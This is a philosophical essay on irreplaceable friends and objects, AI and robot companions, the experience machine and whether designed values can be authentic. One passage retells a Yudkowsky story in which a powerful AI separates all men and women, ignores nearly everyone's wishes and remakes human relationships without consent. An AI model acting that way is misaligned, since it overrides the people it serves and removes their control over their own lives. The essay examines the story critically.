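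The difference between the twin and the Replica shows that history can matter in two ways. One is through its effect on the present and future. In an example from Hugh LaFollette, whom Grau discusses, Jane is friends with Sarah and meets Ruth, who has similar traits. LaFollette points out that it would be imprudent to leave a friendship that works for one that might not. This is a good reason to prefer Sarah to Ruth, but the history of the friendship gives Jane just as much reason to expect success with an exact copy of Sarah as with Sarah herself.

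History can also matter because gratitude and forgiveness, which are a large part of any long friendship, concern what a particular person did. Suppose Mary once sat up all night with you in hospital. You owe thanks to her, not to the Replica, who only seems to remember doing it. If Mary broke a promise, she is the one who should apologise. This makes the preference for the original less mysterious than Grau allows. Parfit would not be persuaded by this alone, since he was also sceptical about desert. But anyone who thinks it would be unfair to blame the Replica for what Mary did has some reason to think they cannot simply transfer their gratitude either.

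So Parfit's example distinguishes attachment to a person from attachment to a type. Someone who loved Mary and was content with any number of Replicas would love something like a novel, which is equally present in every copy. Yet this attitude would be hard to keep up if the machine left Mary alive. She and the Replica would immediately begin to have different experiences, and after a year one might have changed jobs while the other had moved to Lisbon. Someone who kept in touch with both would then have two friends, neither of whom could replace the other.

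People's reactions to the machine may depend on whether they would use it themselves. Those willing to let a Replica carry on their lives can consistently accept a Replica of a friend. Most people aren't willing, and they are hardly being sentimental if they take the same view of their friends. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* adds that treating a loved one as irreplaceable is partly a moral matter, which other accounts neglect. This fits the hospital case, where accepting the swap would mean failing to give Mary what she is owed.

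### Properties that nothing new can have

People refuse to replace other things besides friends. Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, imagines that a demon has destroyed the Sistine Chapel. The best living architects and artists offer to build a new chapel with even more impressive paintings. If only the total amount of artistic value mattered, nobody would have reason to be sad, and it would have been right to knock down the old chapel to make room for the new one. Bradford finds this implication appalling and concludes that some things give people reasons to preserve and cherish them, in addition to the usual reason to bring about as much value as possible.

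Bradford's explanation depends on what she calls unreinstantiable properties, which nothing can newly acquire. New things become red or fuzzy every day, but Michelangelo is dead, so nothing new can have the property of being one of his paintings. Many things can share such a property, as his surviving paintings do, but their number can't grow.

Nearly everything has some property of this kind. A penny has its own scratches and its own path through space and time, but it isn't irreplaceably valuable, so the property must also help explain why the thing is good. Bradford first proposes that an object has irreplaceable value when the properties that make it good are unreinstantiable. This would require a very long list of basic goods, which would have to include coming from Stradivari's workshop, having belonged to Fred Astaire and being a piece of the *Titanic*.

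She therefore adds a level beneath the properties that make things good. A chest is good because it is antique, and it is antique because it dates from the seventeenth century. Many new things will become antique in time, but none will ever date from the seventeenth century. Similarly, the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel is good because it shows great talent, and it shows that talent because of what Michelangelo did. In the final version of her account, a few general properties make things good, and a thing's value is irreplaceable when it has one of these properties because of something that cannot be instantiated again.

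For value to be irreplaceable, an unreinstantiable property must be central to what makes the thing good. Bradford uses this condition to answer the possible objection that everything valuable would be irreplaceable. In her example, Nathan enjoys a beautiful sunset whose exact shades of tangerine and cerise may never appear together again. She answers that the colours can recur, even if the combination never does. The clouds also contain specks of dirt, each with a history that nothing else could have, and the dirt contributes to the colour of the sky. But Bradford replies that the dirt is peripheral, because other specks would have produced an equally beautiful sunset. The dirt on an early nineteenth-century Shaker chair is central, because it forms a patina that reflects the chair's use by generations of ordinary people. If the same grime had built up in the last few years, the patina would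 be fake.

The argument here depends mostly on the distinction between central and peripheral properties, and Bradford leaves open how central a property has to be. She also accepts that irreplaceable value may be more common than it first appears. If Nathan is watching the sunset with a dying friend on their last evening together, the friend's company is central to what makes the evening good, so another equally colourful sunset would not replace it.

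Irreplaceable value doesn't override everything else. In another of Bradford's cases, the demon will destroy a sentimental Thomas Kinkade painting of a cottage unless you live on thin gruel for the rest of your life, which would lower your well-being by at least 100 units a day. The painting is irreplaceable, but you should let it go. Monet's *Water Lilies* might be worth such a sacrifice, because it has more of the general good-making properties, such as beauty and artistic merit.

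An object's irreplaceable value also depends on how many others like it exist. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive. If all but one were lost, people would have much stronger reasons to protect the last one, although it would sound no better than before. Bradford draws the degree of irreplaceable value as a curve resembling 1/*x*, where *x* is the number of objects with the relevant unreinstantiable property. On that curve, if ten violins survived, each would have a tenth of the irreplaceable value of a sole survivor.

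### Roses, guitars and friends

Everyone has a reason to protect a Stradivarius, so Bradford calls its value impersonal. Only a four-year-old's parents have that kind of reason to protect her drawing on the refrigerator. A visitor also has a reason to be careful with it, but for the parents' sake. The drawing has personal irreplaceable value, and so does a person, as someone's loved one. Bradford sets this kind of value aside for separate treatment. She also sets aside the value that everyone has simply as a person, which seems to be equal and necessary, and to rest on features such as consciousness or rational autonomy that new people can have.

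Her analysis nevertheless extends fairly naturally to friends. Sophia Conference's *Why The Rose Matters* (2025) recalls Joseph Raz's discussion of *The Little Prince*, in which a boy is heartbroken to learn that his rose is an ordinary one. A fox teaches him that she is, in Raz's phrase, "made unique by the history of their love." She is the flower he looked after all that time, which no other rose can now become, and this is central to why she matters to him, though it needn't matter to anyone else. *Individuality as difference* explicitly separates irreplaceability from the question of whether it is good in itself to be unlike other people.

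But a history doesn't always make something irreplaceable. In Grau's example, one collector may want the guitar Jimi Hendrix played at Woodstock, while another may be glad to have any guitar he played. Both care about history and would reject a new replica, but the second would happily exchange one of Hendrix's guitars for another. Similarly, someone may miss having an old friend from school and be satisfied with any of several classmates. Grau thinks a loved one is irreplaceable because of a history they share with the person who loves them and with nobody else.

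Irreplaceable goods are easy to confuse with what the philosopher Dale Dorsey calls precious goods, which are good in themselves but short-lived or fragile, such as a small child's intense love for a parent. Such goods are less precious if they will recur.

| | Irreplaceable | Replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| Precious | A last evening with a dying friend | A flower that opens for one night every year |
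| Not precious | The Sistine Chapel ceiling, under good care | A cheap and durable spoon, if anyone values it for itself |

On Dorsey's account, preciousness gives people a reason to pay joyful attention to something while it lasts, but doesn't generally make the thing better. The possibility that illness will end a violinist's career does not make the career worth more. If people lived for thousands of years, their friendships might become less precious, since there would be no hurry to enjoy them, but a friend of 900 years would be no easier to replace. Protecting friendships from death would therefore not, by itself, make them less valuable.

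### Digital objects and digital friends

If friends can be digital, an exact copy may replace them more easily than it could replace a human friend. *Mona Lisa in the Matrix* (Farkas 2023) applies Nelson Goodman's distinction between two kinds of art. A perfect replica of a painting is still a forgery, but every accurate copy of a novel is genuine. Digital objects seem to be like novels, because they are structures of data and any instance of the structure is genuine.

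A programmer could imitate irreplaceability. Farkas imagines a virtual world with a *Mona Lisa* that people can see only in the virtual Louvre, and a program that treats every reproduction as a fake. If a virtual fire destroys the museum, nobody in that world will see the painting again. But the loss depends only on a rule in the program, and someone with access to the program could bring the painting back. Farkas considers treating the program's rules as that world's laws of nature, but admits that this sounds made up. She concludes that digital objects are by nature replaceable and that people are not.

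That leaves open the case of a digital person, or of an avatar that imitates a person. Companies already offer bereaved people conversations with programs trained on a dead relative's messages and recordings. Such a program can't replace a father, however well it imitates him, because it isn't the one who taught his daughter to ride a bicycle. But if she talks to it every Sunday for five years, she and the program will have a history of their own. She might then object if the company replaced it with a new program that had all the transcripts, for the same reason someone might object to Mary Smith's Replica.

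It is hard to tell when an avatar has been replaced. Computers routinely move software by copying it to another machine and deleting the original. If every such move replaces the avatar, the daughter may have lost it dozens of times without noticing. If no move does, it is unclear why a fresh copy with the same transcripts would replace it either. In Mary's case, we can tell which of the two women sat by the hospital bed by following the continuous life of one body. With software, people may have to decide what counts as the same individual, and Farkas's problem then returns, because that decision seems rather like the rule about the virtual Louvre. Parfit's attitude seems more reasonable for software than for human beings.

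People's values could change as well. If they get used to avatars standing in for teachers, colleagues and relatives, they may gradually stop caring who was present at an event. Personal irreplaceability depends on what people care about, so it could fade even if human beings remained just as hard to copy. Some would call this an improvement, but Grau would presumably say that such people no longer loved one another as individuals.

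### Many friends, each irreplaceable

Particularity is a serious obstacle to some kinds of optimization. Suppose a planner could end a friendship worth 10 and start another, between other people, worth 12. The total would rise by 2, but the two friends could accept this arithmetic and still have good reason to refuse, because they value the friendship they have and the new one would not restore it.

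If the planner adds a friendship between two new people, nobody has to give anything up. The new friends will in time become irreplaceable to each other, as earlier friends did. Violin makers can't produce another Stradivarius, but they can produce violins that will one day be irreplaceable for different reasons, and friends become irreplaceable much faster than violins do. One person can have only so many friendships because each takes time and attention, not because of particularity.

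People can value a friend as a particular person even if exact copies of that friend exist. Suppose the planner makes 300 identical towns, each with its own Anna and Ben, who meet at school and remain friends for life. The seventeenth Anna loves the seventeenth Ben. If the planner offered to exchange him for the eighteenth, she could refuse for all the reasons Kolodny and Grau describe, although no test could distinguish the two men. She has never met the eighteenth Ben, and he has never done anything for her. If Bradford's idea of degree applies to friends, each Ben has the highest degree, because only he shares that history with his Anna, however many towns there are.

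Particularity therefore rules out substituting one friend for another, but it does not by itself limit how many friendships there can be. Anna can refuse to exchange her Ben for anyone else's Ben without objecting to the other 299 friendships. Her refusal leaves open whether repetition makes the last friendship add less to the world than the first.

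## Can friends and partners be made to order?

Suppose a company builds a companion to suit Anna and delivers it tomorrow. In twenty years, she may be as unwilling to replace it as she is to replace Ben, her friend since school. That wouldn't settle whether the companion could become her friend, which depends on what friendship requires and how much of it a manufacturer can supply.

### Goodwill and time

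In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that loving wine isn't friendship, because wine can't love anyone back and it would be ridiculous to wish it well. At most, a drinker hopes it will keep so that he can have it later. Friends wish each other well for the other's sake, and each knows that the other does. Two people who have only heard good things about each other may both feel goodwill, but they aren't friends while neither knows how the other feels.

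Aristotle thinks some friendships rest on usefulness or pleasure and end when the usefulness or pleasure does. In the best kind, two good people care for each other because of their characters. These friendships form slowly, since people can't know and trust each other until they have, in the words of a proverb, "eaten salt together". He thinks nobody can have many friends like this, because it is hard to get to know someone well and because love is a kind of excess of feeling that naturally settles on one person. Close friends also want to spend their days together, and someone with many of them would often have to celebrate with one while grieving with another.

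Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, has tried to measure how much time friendship takes. According to the University of Kansas' *How to make friends?* (2018), he first analysed survey responses from 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months and were looking for new friends. Each reported how many hours they had spent with someone they had met since moving, and classed that person as an acquaintance, casual friend, friend or close friend. Hall then asked 112 first-year students about two people they had met in their first two weeks, and followed up four and seven weeks later. He estimated from the two studies that people become casual friends after 40 to 60 hours together, friends after 80 to 100, and close friends after more than 200. Hours spent working together counted for less than hours spent joking or playing games. *331 Time & Close Friendship*, a summary of the research,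 adds that pairs who remained acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in nine weeks.

At that rate, someone with 15 free hours a week, or 780 a year, could make three close friends in a year and have 180 hours left for everyone else. But Hall's studies can't show that the hours produce the friendship. People also spend more time with those they already like, and the students doubled or tripled their time together as they grew closer, which fits either explanation. The figures also show only when people start calling someone a close friend, which may be earlier than Aristotle would have. Even so, time with friends has to come out of a limited number of free hours.

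A company selling companions might escape this limit, because one program can talk to a million customers at once. If a single mind were in all those conversations, it would be celebrating with some customers and grieving with others every second, and it is hard to believe it could be close to any of them. Giving each customer a separate copy would avoid that problem.

### Partners built to please

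Yudkowsky discusses made-to-order lovers in *Interpersonal Entanglement*, another of the essays on what would make a very good future enjoyable. It starts from a joke in an internet chat that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. A catgirl, or catboy, here means a romantic partner that feels nothing and suits its owner's desires perfectly. Yudkowsky treats life in the lair as a minimum standard for visions of the future, and says that anyone whose vision sounds less fun should choose the lair instead.

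Yudkowsky objects that romance may be the most complicated thing people do. Lovers have to be kind to each other, negotiate, and sometimes outwit each other, and sympathy makes one wince when the other does. With a partner that feels nothing, romance becomes a simpler, single-player game. He grants that there is a problem to solve, because men and women on average want somewhat different things, and few people are exactly what anyone else would have ordered. But he would rather change everyone's desires or behaviour a little. He bets that this could remove 90% of the needless frustration for a large part of the population, and people would still love someone who wasn't tailored to them.

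Complexity can't be the whole explanation. A commenter on the essay suggested that the world's best chess player might reasonably find a computer more interesting to play than any human, and a designer could presumably make an artificial lover as complex as a human one, with moods to interpret and secrets to discover. But its owner could never do anything for it. If it acted ill and she brought it soup, nobody would feel any better. She would be like the wine drinker, who can look after the wine only for his own sake. This seems a stronger objection than lost complexity, and it would apply to simple affection as much as to complicated romance.

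A manufacturer could meet that objection by making partners who are conscious. The essay sets this possibility aside, but Yudkowsky also wrote a short story about it. In the story, an inventor gives a young AI the wish to make people happy, along with 107 precautions, including one against tampering with human minds. The AI becomes immensely powerful and concludes that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy. It therefore sends all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, stops them from ageing, and creates new people to be their ideal partners. Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes up in a cell with an astonishingly beautiful woman, who insists that she is conscious and was born five minutes ago. The AI tells him that humanity will be considerably happier, starting in about a week. Almost 90% of humanity has already asked the AI to die. When the figure passes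 90%, another precaution makes it die, but the new world remains as it is.

A hedonist should probably approve of the result, if the AI's forecast is right. Several readers did defend it, and Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. Much of the horror comes from the AI breaking up marriages without asking and ignoring almost everyone's wishes. Suppose instead that only single people received such partners, that they asked for them, and that the partners were happy too. Nobody would lose a wife or husband, and everyone would have someone to care for who could benefit from it. Yudkowsky would still find it sad if men and women had nothing more to do with one another, but he concedes that he can't quite argue that his wish should bind people who don't share it. The concession is reasonable, so anyone who objects to partners made this way has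 to find something wrong with the relationship itself.

### Danaher's defence of robot friends

People become attached to machines that nobody designed to be their friends. In an essay for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, John Danaher describes how soldiers gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a funeral with a 21-gun salute after losing it on a battlefield in Iraq. *Are friends electric?* reports that a Buddhist temple in Japan held a ceremony in 2015 for robot dogs awaiting dismantling. Neither case is friendship in Aristotle's sense, because the goodwill went only one way.

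In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship (2019)*, Danaher argues that people can reasonably regard robots as friends of the best kind. In his version of the Aristotelian ideal, such friends share values and interests, present themselves honestly, treat each other as equals and spend time together in varied circumstances. Future robots might meet all these conditions because they might have minds. His bolder argument is that they would only have to behave as if they did. Suppose Anna believes that her friend Ben cares about her. She has no direct access to his inner life and believes this because he consistently acts as though he cares, so a robot that acted the same way would give her equally good grounds.

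But Anna has more to go on than Ben's behaviour. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, points out that she knows she has feelings and that Ben is the same sort of creature. She also knows roughly how a language model works. It learns statistical patterns in text and uses them to predict what comes next, so she has some reason to doubt that any feeling lies behind its kind words. Similarly, an audience knows that the actor playing Romeo need not be in love, however well he plays the part.

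This is a good reply for current systems, but it depends on what people know about how a system works. If someone eventually creates a computer system with subjective experience, such a companion might mean what it said. Danaher's bolder argument has a deeper problem. Anna wants Ben to care about her, and she treats his behaviour as evidence that he does. Suppose somebody had paid Ben to be her friend for twenty years, he felt nothing for her, and she never found out. His performance would have been perfect, but she would not have had a friend who cared about her.

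Weijers and Munn argue that the feelings people associate with friendship are only a proxy for what really matters, so an AI that lacked them could still be a friend. Prvulovich takes them to mean that caring intentions and behaviour are what matter, and objects that a nurse can have both without being the patient's friend. On this view, part of what people want from a friend is to have been singled out, and a companion designed to care for whoever buys it has not singled anyone out. But babies usually come to love whoever brings them up, so not every kind of love requires singling someone out.

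Friendship might also come in degrees. Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, requires mutual goodwill and treats everything else as optional. She compares Bill, a colleague she shares activities with; May, a pen pal with whom she also shares empathy and a sense of equality; and Sam, an old friend with whom she shares still more. All three are real friends, but to different degrees, and Ryland thinks people can already have a weak friendship with some robots. Her account is sensible for Bill and May, but it supports friendship with robots less than it appears to, because current robots may not have goodwill, and on her own view a relationship without it isn't even a weak friendship.

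Danaher says that even if robots cannot be friends of the best kind, they can still be useful or pleasant, as a tennis partner is. That seems right, provided nobody is deceived. Hornsby considers users deluded if they believe a robot is their friend, but she distinguishes them from users who only imagine it and are in effect playing a game. Elder (2016) considers Paro, a robot seal, a good design for use in the care of elderly patients because few people have met a real seal, so few will mistake the robot for one, while a lifelike robot baby could more easily confuse them.

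### Equality and the freedom to leave

Friends don't have to be equally good at everything. Most of Danaher's friends are more sociable than he is, and some are more dexterous, so he argues that a robot could be equal enough if it were better than people in some ways and worse in others. Ryland replies that an iPhone would then qualify, since it remembers more than its owner and can't create art. She thinks equality of status is more important. If Ann has full legal and social rights and Catherine has fewer because she belongs to an ostracised group, it would be odd to call them imperfect equals. A companion that its owner may sell is worse off than Catherine. It also matters if a companion is far superior to its owner. Aristotle thought that people cannot be friends with gods, who are too far above them, and found it puzzling whether anyone should then wish for a friend to become a god.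 A superintelligent companion without rights would have too much ability and too little status to be its owner's equal.

Ryland likes to talk about dinosaurs, and the voice assistant in her phone never sounds bored or tells her to stop. A human friend would eventually change the subject, so an hour of a friend's patience means something. Aristotle remarks that most people would rather be loved than love, and so they like flatterers, who pretend to love more than they are loved. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* reports Sætra's similar worry that love for a robot would rest on power, convenience and control instead of mutuality and respect. When a company sells the companion, it keeps some of that control. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity.

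| Companion | Does it care about its owner or customer? | Can that person do it any good? | Might it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present-day chatbot | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| A conscious companion designed to adore its owner | Yes | Yes | It could, but it never would |
| A conscious companion with full rights, designed to be good company | Perhaps, in time | Yes | Yes |

Giving companions rights and somewhere else to go would answer most of these complaints. But some companions would then leave, so the manufacturer could no longer promise anyone a friend and would become something like a matchmaker. Designers of mountains likewise can't promise climbers success, because climbers must be able to fail.

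Much of the imbalance comes from one friend being a customer and the other a product, so a planner could reduce it by creating both friends. Suppose the planner creates two people who are likely to get on, gives them equal rights, and arranges for them to live on the same street. If they meet, spend their 200 hours together and become close, their friendship seems to lack nothing that Anna and Ben's has. The planner made the friendship likely but left the two to form it themselves, and could do the same for any number of pairs.

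The conscious companion who adores her owner is harder to judge. She may say truthfully that she stays because she wants to. If something is still wrong, it is probably that someone else chose what she would want, which makes it unclear whether her life is her own.

### A more patient parent

Some care seems so important that its quality matters more than who gives it. Lederman replies to Bostrom that parents may have good reason to change their own child's nappy even if a machine would do it slightly better. This is plausible because a parent who changes a nappy clumsily does little harm. The argument is much weaker when the machine would do far better at something that matters. A father with a violent temper, for example, can't justify keeping his daughter from a gentler carer just because he is her father.

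The reply also depends on whom the child knows. If a robot looks after a girl for six hours a day until she is ten, she will have spent nearly 22,000 hours with it. When she wakes from a nightmare, she may well want the robot for the same reason that another child wants his mother. The value of being comforted by a particular person then counts against the parents. So the reply gives parents a reason to do enough of the caring that their child comes to want it from them, but it doesn't give them a claim to come first whatever they do.

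Families can divide the work with machines, though, since people would rather get some kinds of help from a machine. An old man may hate having his daughter bathe him, and she may come to see him mainly as someone to wash and feed. Danaher argues that robots could improve relationships like theirs by making the dependent person less dependent, so that the two meet on more equal terms. If a robot bathes him, she can spend her visits talking with him. Similarly, parents might let a machine wash bottles at three in the morning and be in a better mood for the bedtime story.

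### What people want from an artificial companion

People already use artificial companions. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, think bonds with AI systems might benefit people substantially but can also do profound harm. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, cite research in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person did, at least temporarily, and other research in which they made it worse.

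Even a clear result would leave the philosophical question open. Suppose a controlled trial gave half of 200 lonely people an AI companion and the other half a weekly visitor, and loneliness scores fell equally in both groups. This would matter to anyone deciding whether to offer AI companions to isolated people, and a hedonist might need to know little else. But the scores measure only how lonely people feel. Anna would not have felt lonely during her twenty years with a paid Ben, so the trial couldn't distinguish her situation from a real friendship.

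Banks and Li came closer to testing that distinction by examining whether people find a companion more promising when they think it has a mind. They recruited passers-by at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and each participant chatted for 15 minutes with the same companion, a Replika character called Jackie. Beforehand, each read one of two randomly assigned descriptions. In one, Jackie drew answers from a database and had no mind or emotion. In the other, Jackie reflected, responded thoughtfully and had a "deep mind and emotion".

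Participants were generally sceptical. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated Jackie's potential to be in sync with them at 2.55 on average, and Jackie's potential to inspire or improve them at 3.29. Those who had read that Jackie had a mind were somewhat less sceptical about being in sync, but no less sceptical about being inspired. Participants who already credited AI with more feeling saw more potential for being in sync, and those who credited it with more ability to think and act saw more potential for inspiration. The link between seeing AI as able to think and act and seeing Jackie as a possible companion held only among people who already had a strong sense of purpose. This doesn't fit the idea that artificial companions appeal mainly to people whose lives lack something.

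Everyone talked to the same Jackie, so the two descriptions must account for the difference between the groups. People's sense of having company therefore seems to depend partly on whether they think anyone is there, which counts somewhat against the view that a good performance is all they want. The evidence is limited, because 15 minutes is far less than 200 hours, and the description that gave Jackie a mind also gave Jackie a warm personality, which may explain part of the difference. That description also worked without anyone having shown that Jackie has a mind, so a manufacturer could presumably get the same benefit by falsely claiming that its product has one.

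A simpler experiment would give everyone the same comforting message and tell half that a person wrote it and half that an AI did. If people found the message less comforting when they thought it came from an AI, they might be prejudiced, or they might be reasoning well, because a person who spends limited free time writing to a friend gives evidence of caring. Lower ratings would show that people value a human sender, but not whether they are right to. Equal ratings would not settle that either, because a hedonist would conclude that the two messages were equally good for their readers, while Aristotle could still answer that only one came from someone who wished them well.

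## Can an authentic life be designed for someone?

A conscious companion whose maker designed her to adore her owner may be sincere when she says she is happy. Someone could still doubt that her life is authentic for three reasons. She may be out of touch with reality, as she would be if her owner only pretended to love her back. Her values may not be her own, because her maker chose them. Or other people may be making the decisions that shape her life. These faults can occur separately. A political prisoner may see his situation clearly and hold convictions he worked out himself, but he decides very little about how he lives.

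### Nozick's three machines

Nozick's experience machine, which feeds experiences to users floating in a tank, is the usual test of whether contact with reality matters. In the original 1974 version, users come out every two years to choose their next experiences. The 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, removes some reasons for refusing that are unrelated to contact with reality. The choice is for life, users forget having made it, and friendly beings from another galaxy provide machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

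Nozick considered whether the only thing wrong with plugging into the experience machine was that a person floating in a tank isn't brave or witty. His transformation machine would let people make themselves brave before plugging in, but he expected them to be reluctant to use it too. He concluded that "something matters in addition to one's experiences and what one is like," a line Forsberg and Skelton quote in *Achievement and Enhancement*.

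People may also want to make a difference to the world, so Nozick added a result machine, which would bring about whatever its user would have brought about. If she would have cured a disease, the machine cures it. He thought this still left something out, because people want to live their lives themselves. Agheli, in *An Intentionalist Refutation of the Experience Machine Debate*, calls the experience machine easily the best known of the three. However, it is the only one that cuts people off from reality. The transformation machine gives them real virtues, though they might wonder whether those virtues are their own, and the result machine produces real cures that they did nothing to discover.

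### What people choose

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (about 84%) preferred reality. A majority can be wrong about what is good for people, so such answers don't refute hedonism on their own, though philosophers have often treated them as a refutation. The argument against hedonism works best as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because contact with it is good for them. The argument is weaker if something else explains their answers better.

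The main rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *Revisiting status quo bias* describes two experiments, with 311 and 316 participants, in which the bias appeared in three out of four scenarios about ordinary decisions, such as dividing a budget. To find out whether it also affects people's answers about the experience machine, de Brigard (2010) reversed the choice in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* He asked students to imagine learning that their lives had been a simulation, which they could now leave. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the simulation, compared with 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. When he said only that real life would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% preferred to stay.

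The prison version shows little, since even someone who valued reality might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The often repeated figure that only 13% choose reality in the reversed case (3 students out of 24) comes from this version. The Monaco result is more surprising, because people who cared a great deal about reality should have found it easy to choose reality.

Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the choice makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing the bias. Weijers tried to balance the two sides by asking students about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55% of students thought the machine would be the better choice for Boris himself, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine.

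The slides for a later talk, Weijers's *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), attribute 16 of these roughly 40 percentage points to removing distractions from the scenario, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between machine and reality. The equal division, which was the change aimed most directly at status quo bias, therefore produced less than a third of the difference, although choosing for a stranger may also have reduced the bias.

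People can also have good reasons to keep the life they have. Basil Smith has argued that someone who leaves a simulation loses particular people and places, so reluctance to leave can be rational. A newer experiment in the same slides supports this. Of 140 American participants, 42% thought it would be best for themselves to enter a machine that simulated improved versions of the people they liked. Weijers told another 101 participants that their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never contact them again. In that group, 68% chose the machine. Many participants apparently wanted to stay in reality because the people they loved were there.

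Replacing the machine with a pill also changes people's answers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hindriks and Douven found that 29% of people would choose an experience machine, but 53% would choose an experience pill. Pills are more familiar than tanks and electrodes, which may explain some of the difference. But the pill also changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so they would still be dealing with the real world. Nozick would predict roughly this result.

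The most direct test makes the two lives equally pleasant. When Rowland rewrote the Boris case this way, 73 of 81 participants chose the real life. Participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 explained the choice by saying that it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gives up no pleasure by choosing the real life, so someone who was 95% sure that only pleasure matters would still choose it in case something else matters too.

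These results are less contradictory than they look. Suppose contact with reality adds 20 to the value of a life. If the real life and the machine life each contain 100 units of pleasure, the real one is better, by 120 to 100. If the machine life instead contains 130 units, the machine life is better, by 130 to 120. Rowland suggests that many people hold a view like this, on which reality is good in itself but pleasure counts for more.

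Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much, since the philosophers Löhr tested in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) were only slightly more consistent than the other participants. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored or embellished part of the scenario. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain people's reluctance to enter the machine. Status quo bias probably does inflate the majority for reality in Nozick's version, but it can hardly explain why nearly everyone chose reality for Boris when he had lived equally in both and would be equally happy in either.

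A planner could pass this test without much trouble. People in a designed town can have real neighbours and true beliefs about where they live. Digital minds in a virtual world could have both too, if they knew the world was virtual and if the other people in it were not just images. Making sure people's values are their own is harder.

### Endorsing one's desires

Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, that people differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. Suppose two addicts take a drug. One wishes he didn't want it, while the other is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Only the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own. This raises the question of whether he must endorse his endorsement too, and so on without end. Frankfurt later answered that the addict need only be satisfied with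 his attitude, meaning that he has no interest in changing it.

Suppose a planner wants someone to look after an orchard and creates Nora, an adult who loves trees, is glad that she does, and has no wish to be different. Nora passes Frankfurt's test because the planner installed the approval along with the desire. Frankfurt accepted such consequences. He thought it didn't matter how someone had come to identify with a desire, since everyone's character has causes outside their control. His view is consistent, but anyone able to give Nora a love of trees could presumably make her pleased about it too, so his test cannot detect competent tampering.

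### Informed and autonomous happiness

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner requires more than endorsement, identifying well-being with authentic happiness. People are normally the authorities on how well their own lives are going, but only if their happiness is informed and autonomous. A woman may have relied happily for years on a partner who was deceiving her. If learning the truth would change her view of those years, her life was going less well than she thought, but if she sincerely wouldn't mind, it may have been going as well as she thought.

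The requirement of autonomy concerns the standards people use to judge their lives. Someone whose family taught her from infancy that she deserved nothing may be satisfied with very little. Her satisfaction is real, and she may know all the facts of her situation, but Sumner wouldn't accept that satisfaction as proof that her life is going well.

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) shows how this differs from the other tests. The state in the novel grows people in bottles, up to 96 identical ones from a single egg, and prepares each group for its future work. Recordings played during sleep teach one caste, the Betas, to be glad they don't have to work as hard as the Alphas. Electric shocks teach babies of a lower caste to hate books and flowers. Most people grow up to enjoy their lives, and take a drug called soma when they don't.

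Huxley's citizens have real jobs and colleagues, and most of them approve of their own desires, so neither Nozick's test nor Frankfurt's identifies the main fault. Sumner's test does, because their conditioning has undermined their ability to judge it, and the state has suppressed the history and literature that might have given them something to compare their lives with. They would presumably report high life satisfaction in a survey, but their answers would mostly reflect the recordings used to condition them.

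Nora is a harder case if her planner tells her exactly how and why she was made and gives her a good library. If she then reads Huxley, thinks about it for a few weeks and goes back to her trees, she is certainly informed. Her autonomy is less clear. Sumner counts programming, along with brainwashing and indoctrination, among the things that undermine autonomy, but he was thinking of influences on someone who already exists or is growing up. Nora's planner did not override any judgement of hers, because there was no earlier Nora who valued something else.

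### Manipulation and starting values

Philosophers have discussed similar cases in the debate about free will. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes Ann, a philosopher who has gradually made philosophy the centre of her life, and her colleague Beth, who is equally gifted but has more interests and publishes less. Their dean hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann overnight, without Beth's knowledge. Beth now works all day and, on reflection, wholly approves of doing so. She and Ann are alike in every respect relevant to Frankfurt's test. Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous with respect to these values, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control what she valued and left her unable to give up her new values.

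Derk Pereboom goes further with a series of four cases in which a man called Plum murders a woman for selfish reasons, after normal deliberation and with full approval of his own motives. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish. In the fourth, he has an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, and concludes that if Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control him, he isn't responsible in the ordinary case either. Michael McKenna reverses the argument, answering that if ordinary people are responsible for what they do, perhaps the programmed Plum is too.

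Pereboom's argument is about blame, and a person may have values of her own without deserving blame for them. But his argument makes it hard to say that Nora's values are not hers merely because something outside her control produced them. A farmer's daughter may love orchards because she grew up in one, and she had as little say in that as Nora had in her design. Nobody chooses their starting values, so if that lack of choice made values inauthentic, nobody would have authentic values.

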